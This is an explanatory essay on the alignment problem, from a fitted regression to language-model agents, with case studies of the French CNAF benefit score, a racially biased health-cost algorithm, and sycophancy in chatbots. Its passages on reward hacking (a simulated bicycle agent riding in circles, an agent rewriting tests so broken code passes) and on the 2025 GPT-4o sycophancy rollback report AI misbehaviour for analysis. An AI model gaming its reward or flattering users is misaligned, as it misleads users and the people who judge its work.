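# The alignment question from spreadsheet-scale models to artificial intelligence

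## What fitted models share, from a regression to an AI agent

The alignment problem is the difficulty of getting a machine-learning model to do what the people responsible for it want. A model is a formula or program that turns inputs into predictions, text or actions, using numbers fitted to data. Examples include spam filters, the scores that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and the chatbots and coding assistants of the 2020s, which are vastly larger. The difficulty arises because fitting needs a measurable target, and people often want things they have not measured or cannot measure.

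Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) brought the phrase to general readers. It describes the models replacing human judgment as ranging from something that fits on a spreadsheet to a system that "might credibly be called 'artificial intelligence.'" Christian argues that models across this range share one problem: they may not do what the people trying to teach them want or expect.

That claim was contested. When Christian began full-time work on the book in 2016, two groups were worried about machine learning for what looked like different reasons. Readers of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* feared a catastrophe caused by some future AI. Readers of Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* objected to scoring systems already in use. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published as *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (2021), he recalled his hunch that the two concerns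 belonged together, that "six-parameter linear classifiers" for parole and language models with 100 billion parameters were "kind of the same project". About half the people he tried this on agreed, including Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic. Christian thought that opinion had since moved his way, but that is his impression of the people he talks to, and wider agreement wouldn't settle the matter. It is better to start with how people make these models, because the resemblance there is exact enough to check.

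### Fitting a line

Suppose a warehouse supervisor wants to predict how long an order will take to pack. The supervisor times five orders and fits a straight line to the results, so that the predicted time is a fixed number of minutes plus a number of minutes per item. Those two numbers are the model's parameters, the numbers that fitting sets. The best-fitting line is 1.7 minutes plus 2.1 minutes per item.

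| Items in the order | Minutes taken | Minutes predicted | Error | Error squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 5 | 5.9 | −0.9 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 9 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 10 | 10.1 | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 12 | 12.2 | −0.2 | 0.04 |

The squared errors in the last column add up to 1.90. The line is called "best-fitting" because no other straight line gives a smaller total for these five orders. Statisticians call this method least squares. The total is the loss, the number that fitting makes as small as possible.

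The supervisor has chosen a family of formulas, the data, a loss, and a procedure that lowers the loss. Every model discussed below requires the same four choices. Here the formulas are straight lines, which rules out curves from the start, and the data are the five timed orders.

A straight line can be fitted with school algebra. The average order has 3 items and takes 8 minutes. For each of the five orders, we multiply its difference from the average number of items by its difference from the average time. These products add up to 21. The squared differences in items add up to 10, so the slope is 21 divided by 10, or 2.1. The line has to pass through the average order, so the fixed part is 8 − 2.1 × 3 = 1.7.

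Most larger models have no such shortcut, so their makers use gradient descent. They start with any parameter values, work out for each parameter which direction lowers the loss and how steeply, move every parameter a little that way, and repeat. This works on the packing line too. With both parameters at zero, the loss is 366. One step (with a step size of 0.01) takes the parameters to 0.8 and 2.82 and the loss to 15.0. A second step takes the loss to 3.2, and after a couple of hundred more it settles at 1.90, giving the same line as the algebra.

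### The same four parts in larger models

Logistic regression, widely used in credit and crime scoring, differs only slightly from the straight-line model. It also adds up weighted inputs, but then converts the sum to a probability between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 becomes 50%, and a sum of −1 becomes about 27%. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. When the model gives a 27% probability of reoffending, the loss is 1.31 if the person reoffends and 0.31 if they do not. Christian's parole classifiers are this small, with about six parameters.

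Boosted trees use a different family of formulas and a different fitting procedure. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs (more than two earlier convictions? under 25?) with a number at the end of every path. Boosting fits one small tree, calculates the remaining errors, fits the next tree to those, and adds the trees together. A tree three questions deep has seven cut-off points and eight end values, so five hundred such trees contain 7,500 fitted numbers.

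Neural networks are built from artificial neurons, which Walter Pitts and Warren McCulloch proposed in the 1940s. Their neuron adds up its inputs and passes on a signal if the sum crosses a threshold. Later versions replaced the hard threshold with smoother functions, and a single neuron that uses the logistic function is a logistic regression. Stacking neurons in layers lets a network fit more complex patterns, but only if their outputs are nonlinear, because layers of purely linear neurons reduce to one linear formula. Programmers use backpropagation to work out how to adjust every weight at once to reduce the error. Christian told Wiblin and Harris that it is basically the chain rule from calculus. His example of a network's size was AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of neural networks, which he recalled had about 60 million connections.

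A language model is a large neural network first trained to predict text. Nobody has to label the data, because the next word in any document serves as the right answer. As in logistic regression, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion connections.

An agent, which today usually means a language model that takes a series of actions towards a task, is harder to fit into the scheme. Developers train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a reward for the outcome, and is adjusted to make rewarded behaviour more likely. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes this with the same four parts. The formulas are the policies that a neural network can express, the data are draws from a collection of tasks, the loss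 is the negative of the reward, averaged over the model's attempts, and the procedure is gradient descent. This works formally, but it leaves out a difference that Christian stressed in his interview, which is that the model partly produces its own data. The five orders in the packing example stay the same whatever line the supervisor draws, whereas an agent that turns left in a maze sees something different next from one that turns right. Rewards may also arrive only after a long chain of steps, which makes it necessary to determine which steps earned them.

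| Model | Family of formulas | Data | Loss | Procedure | Example size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Weighted sum turned into a probability | Past cases with known outcomes | Minus log probability of the true outcome | Gradient descent or a close relative | 6 (parole classifier) |
| Boosted trees | Sum of many small decision trees | Past cases with known outcomes | Log loss or squared error | Add one tree at a time | 7,500 (500 small trees) |
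| Neural network | Layers of neurons | Labelled photographs | Minus log probability of the right label | Gradient descent with backpropagation | About 60 million (AlexNet) |
| Language model | Many more layers of neurons | Text, with the next word as the answer | Minus log probability of the next word | Gradient descent with backpropagation | 175 billion (GPT-3) |
| Agent | Policies that a neural network can express | Tasks, and the model's own attempts at them | Minus the reward | Gradient descent on the reward | 1.05 trillion (Mistral Large 4) |

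The last figure comes from a model that the French company Mistral unveiled on 6 October 2026. According to Tech.eu's *Mistral unveils le Chonk* (2026), the company has opened it to developers in preview and claims strong results in agent work, though the only evidence so far is Mistral's own word. Mistral's documentation (2026) gives 1.05 trillion parameters in total, of which 52 billion are active. The model is a mixture of experts, so each piece of text passes through only a fraction of the network. Its size can therefore be given as either the total or the active count, which differ by a factor of about twenty.

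### A language model in a spreadsheet

Christian's lower limit, something that fits on a spreadsheet, can include a language model. According to The Decoder's *Developer squeezes entire GPT-2 AI model into a single Excel spreadsheet*, the software developer Ishan Anand rebuilt the small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, in an Excel file with all 124 million parameters. The file takes up about 1.2 gigabytes and runs locally, using only Excel's built-in functions. A user types some words into a cell, and about a minute later the most likely next word appears in another. Given the opening "Mike is fast, he moves", the spreadsheet produced "fast".

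A developer called Dabo also put the architecture of a smaller model, a GPT with about 85,000 parameters, into a Mac spreadsheet, which jpluimers (2024) shared in *dabochen/spreadsheet-is-all-you-need*.

Regressions and language models of any size consist of multiplications, additions and a few nonlinear functions. A spreadsheet can do all of these, so "fits on a spreadsheet" does not separate the two. The practical limits are storage and time. An Excel sheet has about 17 billion cells, so at one parameter per cell Mistral Large 4 would need 62 sheets. With as many bytes per parameter as Anand's file, it would take up about ten terabytes, and if the waiting time grew in proportion to the active parameters, each word would take about seven hours.

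The demonstration has limits, though. OpenAI had fitted GPT-2 years before, and Anand copied the results into Excel, so three of the four parts (the data, the loss and the procedure) were never in the spreadsheet. His version can also take in only ten tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, too few for nearly everything that people use language models for. And although every parameter is visible in a labelled cell, that does not make the model's behaviour readable. With two parameters, anyone can see that an extra item adds 2.1 minutes, but nobody learns anything comparable from looking at 124 million cells.

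### What "aligned" means

The packing line has the smallest loss of any straight line on those five orders, but it may still be useless. Perhaps the supervisor timed one experienced packer on a quiet morning, and the warehouse wants to know what to promise customers in December. The five timings and the squared errors are a proxy, the measurable target and data that stand in for the goal of making a promise the warehouse can keep.

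Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, two researchers in learning theory, use "alignment problem" to mean the gap between the true objective and the proxy that a model learns from. They point out that this gap is old. Someone who wants a classifier to make few mistakes may train it on a different, smoother loss because it is easier to minimise. The gap can also come from the data. A cow detector that has only seen cows in grassy fields may rely on the grass and fail on a cow standing on sand. The researchers therefore count both the loss and the choice of data as parts of the proxy. At the other end of the scale, a model can write code that passes every supplied test and runs fast but has a bug that shows up only on an input nobody tried. They add that optimising an incomplete criterion is enough to cause this, without any deception.

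Their example of a self-driving car shows how the gap can remain however well a model is fitted. The true objective is to drive safely and comfortably, but nobody knows how to write that down in full as a loss, so the makers train the car to imitate human drivers. On a wide road, people hold slightly different positions in the lane, and a model can lower its loss a little by matching that spread more closely. Rare hazards barely affect the average loss. Suppose a hazard appears in one of every 100,000 moments of driving. Model A gives a 50% probability to steering round the obstacle, for a loss of 0.69 at that moment, while model B gives 99%, for a loss of 0.01. Averaged over all driving, A's failing adds about 0.000007 to its loss. If A's loss is just 0.001 lower on the routine stretches, that advantage is nearly 150 times the penalty, so A has the lower proxy loss even though it is more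 likely to hit the obstacle. More driving data of the same kind would only confirm the ranking.

The gap can close if the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and a sound proof checker decides what counts as success, because passing the check is then the goal. Very little else that people want from models is like that. For the rest, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose replacing the single proxy with many specific requirements, each with its own loss, data and pass mark, and testing the model on requirements it did not encounter in training. They also prove how much testing is needed for a given level of confidence. They acknowledge that problems remain, including how to choose requirements that capture the intention.

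Their definition suits Christian's claim because it refers to nothing inside the model. It requires only a proxy that somebody used and a goal that somebody had, and these exist for a two-parameter line as much as for a trillion-parameter agent. Alignment is then the degree to which success on the proxy is also success on the goal. But some of the unity comes from the definition. Calling the gap between proxy and goal "misalignment" in both cases does not show that the same check will find it or the same repair will close it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua name two problems that get worse with scale: people give more capable models tasks whose objectives are harder to specify, and more capable models can exploit subtler gaps in the proxy.

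People who work on advanced AI widely use a narrower definition. In his 2018 essay *Clarifying "AI alignment"*, the researcher Paul Christiano called an AI aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He had in mind something like a hard-working human assistant, who may misread an instruction or lack knowledge but is still trying to help. On this view, incompetence is a separate problem from misalignment, however much damage it does.

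The two definitions classify cases differently. The cow detector that fails on sand is misaligned in the wide sense, but Christiano's narrow sense hardly applies to it, because a cow detector is not trying to do anything. An agent that rewrites a test so that its broken code will pass is misaligned in the wide sense if the operator wanted working code. It is misaligned in the narrow sense only if it was trying to do something other than what the operator wanted, and whether large models have goals in any such sense is disputed.

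The two definitions suit different purposes. Christiano's separates a concern that applies only to systems capable of trying from ordinary errors. But it excludes every regression, which makes Christian's claim false by definition. That claim is worth testing only in the wider sense, so from here on "alignment" means the match between proxy and goal unless otherwise noted.

### Four scales in one word

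Christian wrote that models "range in complexity", and people often talk of a spectrum from simple models to advanced AI. The word "spectrum" covers at least four different quantities, though it suggests only one, and a system can easily be high on one and low on another.

The number of parameters, which people often quote, is a poor guide to the breadth of a model's tasks. AlexNet, with some 60 million parameters, can only sort photographs into categories, while the small version of GPT-2 has only about twice as many and will continue text in any field, if not very well. Whatever the size of the network, breadth affects alignment because a broader task is harder to write down. For example, "detect a cow" is easier to assess than "drive safely and comfortably".

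Optimisation pressure, meaning how hard a search or training process pushes the proxy up, is another separate factor. In the 1990s a group of Danish researchers trained an agent, tiny by present standards, to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination. As Christian told the story to Wiblin and Harris, a reward for arrival alone gave the agent nothing to learn from, so the researchers added points for progress towards the goal and left it training over a long weekend. When they came back, the agent was riding in circles as fast as it could. It earned points on the half of each circle that took it towards the goal, and they had forgotten to deduct points for the other half. A persistent search and a flawed reward were enough to cause this failure, even with a narrow task and a small model. Least squares, by contrast, finds the exact minimum of its loss and stops, and with only two parameters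 to adjust, it has little room to exploit flaws in that loss.

A model's freedom to act depends more on how it is set up and used than on the model itself. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat autonomy as a matter of degree, from systems that people operate entirely by hand to systems that run with no human involvement. They tie it to how a system interacts with its surroundings, regardless of the technique used to build it. In their recruitment example, a system's output is a recommendation if a person evaluates the suggested candidate, and a decision if the employer applies the output automatically. The model's parameters need not differ between the two cases. A six-parameter classifier that decides someone's parole can therefore have more freedom to act than a trillion-parameter model whose user ignores its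 suggestions.

The number of people a model affects does not depend on any of the four. Christian noted that Facebook was using deep Q-networks to decide which notifications to send, the same architecture with which the AI company DeepMind had played Atari games at superhuman level. The stakes were points in a video game for DeepMind's system and the attention of a large part of the world's population for Facebook's. Small formulas can also affect very many people. The French family-benefits agency uses an ordinary statistical model to score millions of households and pick which ones to check.

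These distinctions matter when someone applies a finding about one system to another. If a failure came from a badly chosen target, a difference in parameter count may be irrelevant. If the failure appeared only after months of heavy optimisation, its absence from a quickly fitted regression is no evidence that a model optimised that heavily will avoid it.

### Where European law draws a line

Legislators need a definite boundary rather than a set of sliding scales, because a legal duty either applies or does not. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers "AI systems", and its definition of the term has applied since 2 February 2025. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some degree of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. For stated or unstated objectives, the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs",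 such as forecasts or decisions, that can affect physical or virtual environments. The definition sets no size threshold. Its main test is inference, which the European Commission reads as including learning that happens while people build the system.

Those words alone would make nearly every fitted model an AI system, including the one for the packing line. The Commission's guidelines of 29 July 2025 narrow the scope by excluding several groups of systems, for reasons that differ by group.

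Ordinary spreadsheet software without AI functions is excluded because it follows fixed rules that people wrote, with no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. This distinction sensibly depends on where the numbers came from. Anand's file, which implements GPT-2, would not be excluded just for being a spreadsheet, because the model's parameters came from training.

The Commission excludes simple predictors, whose results a basic statistical rule could match, "due to [their] performance". Examples include always forecasting the historical average price of a share, or using last week's average temperature as the forecast for tomorrow. The Commission accepts that such systems may technically count as machine learning.

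The troublesome passage is the one on regression, which excludes systems used to improve mathematical optimisation, or to speed up and approximate traditional optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". The reason given is that these systems can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing". Many years of established use may be one sign of this. The engineering examples include a learned model that replaces part of a weather simulation to speed it up, and a model that predicts traffic on a satellite network so that the operator can allocate bandwidth. According to the Commission, any adjustments in these systems improve computational performance without changing how the systems make decisions.

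The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaigning organisation, argues that the guidelines do not exclude a logistic regression that a welfare office uses to decide who gets a benefit, even though they name the method and say "outside the scope". ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) responds to the first version, from February 2025, but the passages it quotes are also in the July text. It argues that regression appears as an example within the context of optimisation systems, and that the Commission's exclusion there covers adjustments to how efficiently a system computes, as opposed to adjustments of a decision-making model. A regression fitted to decide on benefits is a decision-making model, and the Act lists the evaluation of people's eligibility for essential public assistance among its high-risk uses, so on this argument the regression is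 covered.

ICCL also criticises the reasons. According to a recital of the Act, inference goes beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling". Any one of these should be enough, and fitted models plainly do at least one. ICCL objects that a technique's age should be irrelevant, and it finds the appeal to performance just as strange.

ICCL seems to have the stronger argument on the text. Elsewhere in the same guidelines, the Commission lists supervised learning from labelled examples as a standard AI technique, using a spam filter as its example, and a logistic regression fitted to past benefit cases is supervised learning. An agency's best counterargument is that its regression performs no better than a basic statistical rule and so falls under the exclusion for simple predictors. But every example given for that exclusion is an average or close to one, and an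 agency that says its scoring model is no better than guessing the average weakens its case for using the model at all. The question remains open because the guidelines are not binding, the Commission itself warns against applying the definition mechanically, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative reading.

Even among systems that meet the definition, the Commission says that the vast majority will face no requirements under the Act. The Act reserves its duties for prohibited practices, high-risk uses and some cases of transparency, with separate rules for general-purpose models. The definition is meant to allocate legal duties, not to mark where models start to go wrong. The same recital does recognise that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose, which is the gap that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe. The Commission explains that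 an objective can be something like a cost function written by the developer, while the purpose is the use the provider has in mind. A benefits regression has both, whether or not a court would call it an AI system.

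## Checking whether the measured target stands for the goal

A reviewer should check a model's target before looking at its accuracy. The reviewer first writes down the goal in a sentence that the people affected would recognise, then writes down exactly what the developers measured, including the unit, any threshold, the period and whose cases they used. The next step is to list cases in which the goal and the measure disagree. If a better measure exists, the reviewer can refit the model on it and compare which cases each version picks out.

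People tend to skip the second step, usually because the target has a reassuring name, such as "risk" or "quality". The column seems to need no description until someone asks how its values were produced.

### What the French benefit score counts

The French family-benefits agency, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), has published enough about its risk score for readers to test whether the score's measured target stands for its goal. The agency's local offices pay benefits to 13.8 million households every month, and since January 2026 they have used a new version of the score to help choose which households to check. CNAF's press pack *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) gives the purpose as paying people what they are entitled to. That includes correcting overpayments and finding money the agency owes claimants,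 so the goal covers errors in both directions.

The target covers overpayments but not underpayments. According to CNAF's technical note, *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), the model predicts whether a household's file contains an overpayment that totals at least 600 euros and runs for at least six months. The data came from an annual audit in which inspectors check 6,000 files chosen at random. Two years of audits supplied 12,000 files, 18% of which contained such an overpayment. The random selection is a strength because it keeps the data from over-representing households that inspectors already suspected.

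A few invented households show where the goal and the target part.

| Household | Paid correctly? | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid 100 euros a month for eight months | No | 1 |
| Underpaid 100 euros a month for eight months | No | 0 |
| Overpaid 300 euros a month for four months | No | 0 |
| Overpaid 50 euros a month for ten months | No | 0 |
| Overpaid 1,000 euros a month for a year through fraud | No | 1 |
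| Paid the right amount | Yes | 0 |

The underpaid household gets the same 0 as the one with nothing wrong. Fitting therefore doesn't train the model to distinguish the two, and inspectors will find the underpayment only if the household also resembles an overpaid one.

CNAF defends the choice on the grounds that overpayments are more common and more likely to persist. From its audits, it estimates that 60% of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments. The six-month minimum also keeps inspectors away from errors that would have been corrected without them. These are fair reasons to give underpayments less weight, but not to ignore them. A quarter of the money corrected by the agency's checks in 2024 was owed to claimants, and two years is a long time for a poor family to be underpaid. The 10% estimate also implies that the audits record underpayments,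 so the agency seems to already have the data for a two-sided target, such as an error of 600 euros in either direction.

CNAF acknowledges in its note that larger benefits "mechanically" raise the chance of crossing the 600-euro threshold. Suppose two households are each overpaid by 20% for six months. One should receive 150 euros a month and gets 180 euros too much in total, while the other should receive 900 and gets 1,080 too much. Only the second overpayment is large enough to count. Since most of the larger means-tested payments go to poorer households, a threshold in euros would raise their scores even if everyone made proportionally equal mistakes. The agency may have good reason to pursue the larger sums, but that is a decision about what to target, and the higher scores it produces are not evidence that poorer people are less honest.

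The target has also shifted, although its wording has not changed. The previous model, built in 2018, used the same 600-euro figure, when 600 euros were worth more. Weighting the family groups in CNAF's *Modèle DMDE 2018*, a table of that model's variables, puts about 11% of sampled households in the target, compared with 18% in the newer sample. Inflation may not fully explain the increase, because benefit rules also changed.

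### Scoring one household

The score comes from two logistic regressions, because France began filling in claimants' quarterly income declarations for them, in most of the country from March 2025. The regression for the months before that change has 17 variables, and the one for the months since has 11. CNAF's note gives a multiplier for every possible answer, so a reader can score a household by hand.

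For example, a mother lives with her two children, the elder a 20-year-old student. She earns 80% of the minimum wage and receives 500 euros a month in benefits, including 180 from the *prime d'activité*, a top-up for low-paid workers. She does not receive the RSA, France's minimum-income benefit. She has declared that she gets no child support.

| Her answers | Multiplier before pre-filling | Multiplier after pre-filling |
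|---|---|---|
| Lone adult, working | 1 | 1 |
| A child over 19 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| A child who is a student | 1.5 | Not used |
| Benefits of 200 to 1,400 euros a month | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Top-up of 150 to 250 euros a month | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Income of 0.6 to 1 times the minimum wage | 1.1 | 1 |
| Answered the child-support question | 1.9 | Not used |
| All other variables | 1 | 1 |
| Product | 13.4 | 7.6 |

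The child-support multiplier is 1.9 whether a household declares that it receives support or declares that it does not. It is 1 only for households to which the question does not apply.

These numbers multiply odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. (The regression adds the logarithms of the multipliers, which is equivalent.) The mother's odds of a long, large overpayment are therefore 13.4 times those of a reference household with a 1 on every line, or 7.6 times under the newer regression. The note gives no starting odds, so the products only compare households. If we assume that the reference household has a 4% probability in both regressions, hers is about 36% in the first and 24% in the second. The agency averages the two scores, weighted by how many of the last 24 months each covers, so at the start of March 2026, with 12 months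 each, her score would have been about 30%.

The newer regression also multiplies her odds by 2.9 if she lowers the pre-filled income on at least two declarations by more than 150 euros a month on average and the specialist unit does not review her corrections. This raises the product from 7.6 to 21.9, although her corrections may have been correct. Corrections are unusual, since claimants accept 96% of pre-filled declarations without asking for changes, according to CNAF (2026).

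The score reflects how often audited households with similar answers had large overpayments. Nothing in the table is evidence that this mother has made a mistake, and her score would be the same if the agency owed her 1,000 euros.

### The case before the Conseil d'État

Inspectors receive a list of files in descending order of score and choose from it, taking other information and their travel routes into account. Of the 91,000 in-person checks in 2024, 46% came from the score. As CNAF stresses, fewer than 1% of all its checks start from the score, but 92% of all its checks are automatic data exchanges with other public bodies.

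In October 2024, fifteen organisations took the agency to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in case no. 498440. The agency had not answered a request to stop using the score, and the application, which Amnesty International (2024) published in English, challenges that silence as an implicit refusal. Ten more organisations, including the trade union CGT, joined in January 2026, according to the digital-rights association La Quadrature du Net (2026), which leads the case.

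Their best evidence comes from the agency's own statisticians, who in October 2025 compared households scoring in the top 5% with all claimants in 2024. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, a brief to the court dated 30 January 2026, lists the groups that the study found over-represented in this top group under both the old and the new model. They include people on the minimum-income benefit or the in-work top-up, households with an unemployed adult, lone parents (especially women), and households where the claimant or their partner has a non-EU nationality. The new model uses neither sex nor nationality, but other variables that differ between these groups are enough to produce the pattern.

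CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025), the minutes of an ethics working group, gives the figures for lone parents. In the audit, 31% of lone-parent families had a long, large overpayment, compared with 18% of all households. They accounted for 27% of all such overpayments, which implies they are about 16% of households. Yet they make up 43% of the top 5% of scores under the 17-variable regression and 40% under the 11-variable one.

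Lone parents' share at the top of the list was also 43% under the old model, even though that model multiplied the odds by 1.7 for lone-parent families and the new one has no such variable. Ranking adds to the imbalance because a group with a higher average risk makes up more of the highest scores. Under the old model, lone parents were 49% of the top 1%. The agency expects their share of checks to fall as inspectors work further down the list. Whether 43% is unfair to a group that does have more overpayments depends on the measure of fairness, and common measures conflict.

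In its reply to the court on 20 January 2026, as quoted by La Quadrature du Net, the agency dismissed its own study as neither reliable nor significant. It accepted that the score "by construction" affects low-income households more than better-off ones. But it added that households with no income are less affected, and that choosing files at random, or by the size of the benefit, would put more pressure on other groups. It also argued that it needs the criteria anyway to calculate benefits. The challengers answer that needing a fact to calculate a payment does not justify using it to decide whom to inspect.

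The challengers have the stronger case on the study. Checks prompted by the score reached about 1.9% of households in 2021, and according to the agency's minutes, the great majority of the files checked are in the top 5% of scores. The agency has a point that inspectors do not simply follow the list, since under the old model they left 37% of files scoring 0.9 or more unchecked for a year. But according to the same minutes, they check almost all of the top 1%. How closely inspectors follow the score matters legally because EU data-protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision.

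The Défenseur des droits, France's independent rights watchdog, sent the court an unpublished opinion that supports the challengers. According to Génération-NT's *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations*, the watchdog found that a presumption of indirect discrimination "seems established". La Quadrature du Net expected a public hearing in spring 2026. No ruling appears to have been published by early October.

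The dispute is mostly about who ends up on the list and which variables put them there. A different target might change both, but CNAF has not tried one. According to its minutes, it cannot measure the effect of a change such as a 1,000-euro threshold without building a complete new model, which it considers disproportionate work. Outsiders cannot test a different target either, because the agency released the model's code but not the training data, as Clubic's *Oui, la CAF a ouvert son algorithme, mais la transparence s'arrête là* reports. CNAF plans to track the underpayments that score-based checks turn up and compare the results with a random draw. This will show what the current target misses, but not what a better target would find.

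### Health costs and health needs

Refitting on a different target can be very informative, as Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). They studied a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as more attention from nurses and easier access to appointments. The goal was to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the score predicted how much a patient's care would cost.

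The researchers had records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large teaching hospital, where a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, 26% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Black patients also had worse laboratory results and blood-pressure readings.

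The model didn't use race, and it predicted its target well. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. But the health system spent about 1,800 dollars less per patient each year on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The model would have passed an ordinary accuracy check, even one done separately for each group.

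Obermeyer and his colleagues then kept the inputs and changed the target. When they trained a model to predict total costs, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring 3%. When they trained it to predict the number of active chronic illnesses, the share was 26.7%.

The same paper also reports a larger change, from 17.7% to 46.5%, which comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The change measures the size of the disparity. It is often quoted as the effect of fixing the algorithm, but no refitted model produced it.

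The maker of the algorithm confirmed the problem on its own national data and worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The new target cut the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores by 84%. A count of illnesses is still a proxy for need because it includes only illnesses a doctor has diagnosed, so a patient who rarely sees a doctor will look healthier than they are. But the count is much closer to need than cost is, and it was already in the records.

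### What language models learn to match

A language model usually goes through several kinds of training, and the same check applies to the target of each. The first is next-word prediction, where the developers may want true answers but the training data records what people wrote. Suppose that 70% of the documents containing the words "the capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 30% with "Sydney". A model that gives the two words exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives Canberra 99% and Sydney 1% is closer to the truth, but its average loss is 1.39, so training pushes it back towards giving Sydney 30%. The surrounding text often indicates how careful the writer was, and large models use this to better imitate both careful and careless writers.

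To get from imitation to helpful answers, developers collect human ratings. A rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the one they prefer. The developers then train a reward model to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts the rater's choice. The prediction uses the same logistic function as the French benefit score, so a one-point lead means a 73% chance that the rater prefers that answer. Finally, the developers train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The ratings measure which answer raters preferred while reading, which may not be the better one if they missed an error or found the wrong answer more pleasant to read.

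In mathematics and programming, an automatic test can often replace the rater. A program compares the final result with a known solution or runs the model's code on a set of examples. Flattery doesn't affect such a test, but the test can miss bugs. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), Jiawei Liu and colleagues expanded the tests for a popular set of programming problems to about 80 times as many, and the success rates of the models of that time fell by up to 28.9%. The missing tests had inflated the scores of finished models. In a training target, the same gap would reward faulty code, and heavier training can teach a model to find and exploit such gaps, which is called reward hacking.

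### How approval produces flattery

Training on approval tends to produce sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues traced this to the ratings. They took pairs of answers that people had compared and labelled each answer for features such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. They then fitted a logistic regression, small enough for a spreadsheet, to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Agreement with the user was one of the strongest predictors, which revealed a flaw in the target used to train much larger models. Truthfulness also predicted the choice, so the ratings still had considerable value.

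In the best-known case, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, and OpenAI acknowledged that it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI's update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users can favour agreeable answers. This is the company's own diagnosis, and because it changed several things at once, its account doesn't show how much of the effect came from the ratings.

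OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific launch test for sycophancy and released the model, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because, like the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, it measured whether people liked the answers.

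OpenAI later added sycophancy tests to its launch process. When it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on its own test, which was designed to provoke them. Other measurements gave less favorable results.

In *ELEPHANT* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues measured sycophancy without deciding who was right. They described each moral conflict to 11 models twice, once from each person's side. In 48% of cases, the models told both people that they were not in the wrong. If the two accounts really were incompatible, at least one of those answers had to be bad.

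*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), by Cheng and other colleagues, later studied the effect on users. Answers from 11 models, all dating from 2025 or earlier, endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human answers did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the flattering answers more and preferred them.

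The hospital score and the chatbot failed in the same way, by doing well on a measure that left out part of the goal. Writing down what the developers measured exposes the failure in both cases, but it is harder to correct in large models like the chatbot. Obermeyer and his colleagues could replace costs with illnesses, and CNAF could fit its next model to errors in both directions. Nobody has a complete measure of a good answer to replace the ratings with. Developers can add tests for sycophancy, factual errors and other known faults, but each test covers only part of what makes an answer good. Asking people to judge the whole answer brings back the original problem, because Cheng's participants judged the flattering answers to be better.

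## Checking whether the requirements can all be met at once

A model can have the right target and still fail some of the people it serves, because no single model can meet all their requirements. The argument over lone parents in the French benefit score is partly about such a conflict. To check for one, a reviewer writes down what each group requires of the model, as a number where possible, and works out whether all the requirements can be met at once. If they can't, somebody has already chosen between them, perhaps without noticing.

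### The two sides of the COMPAS dispute

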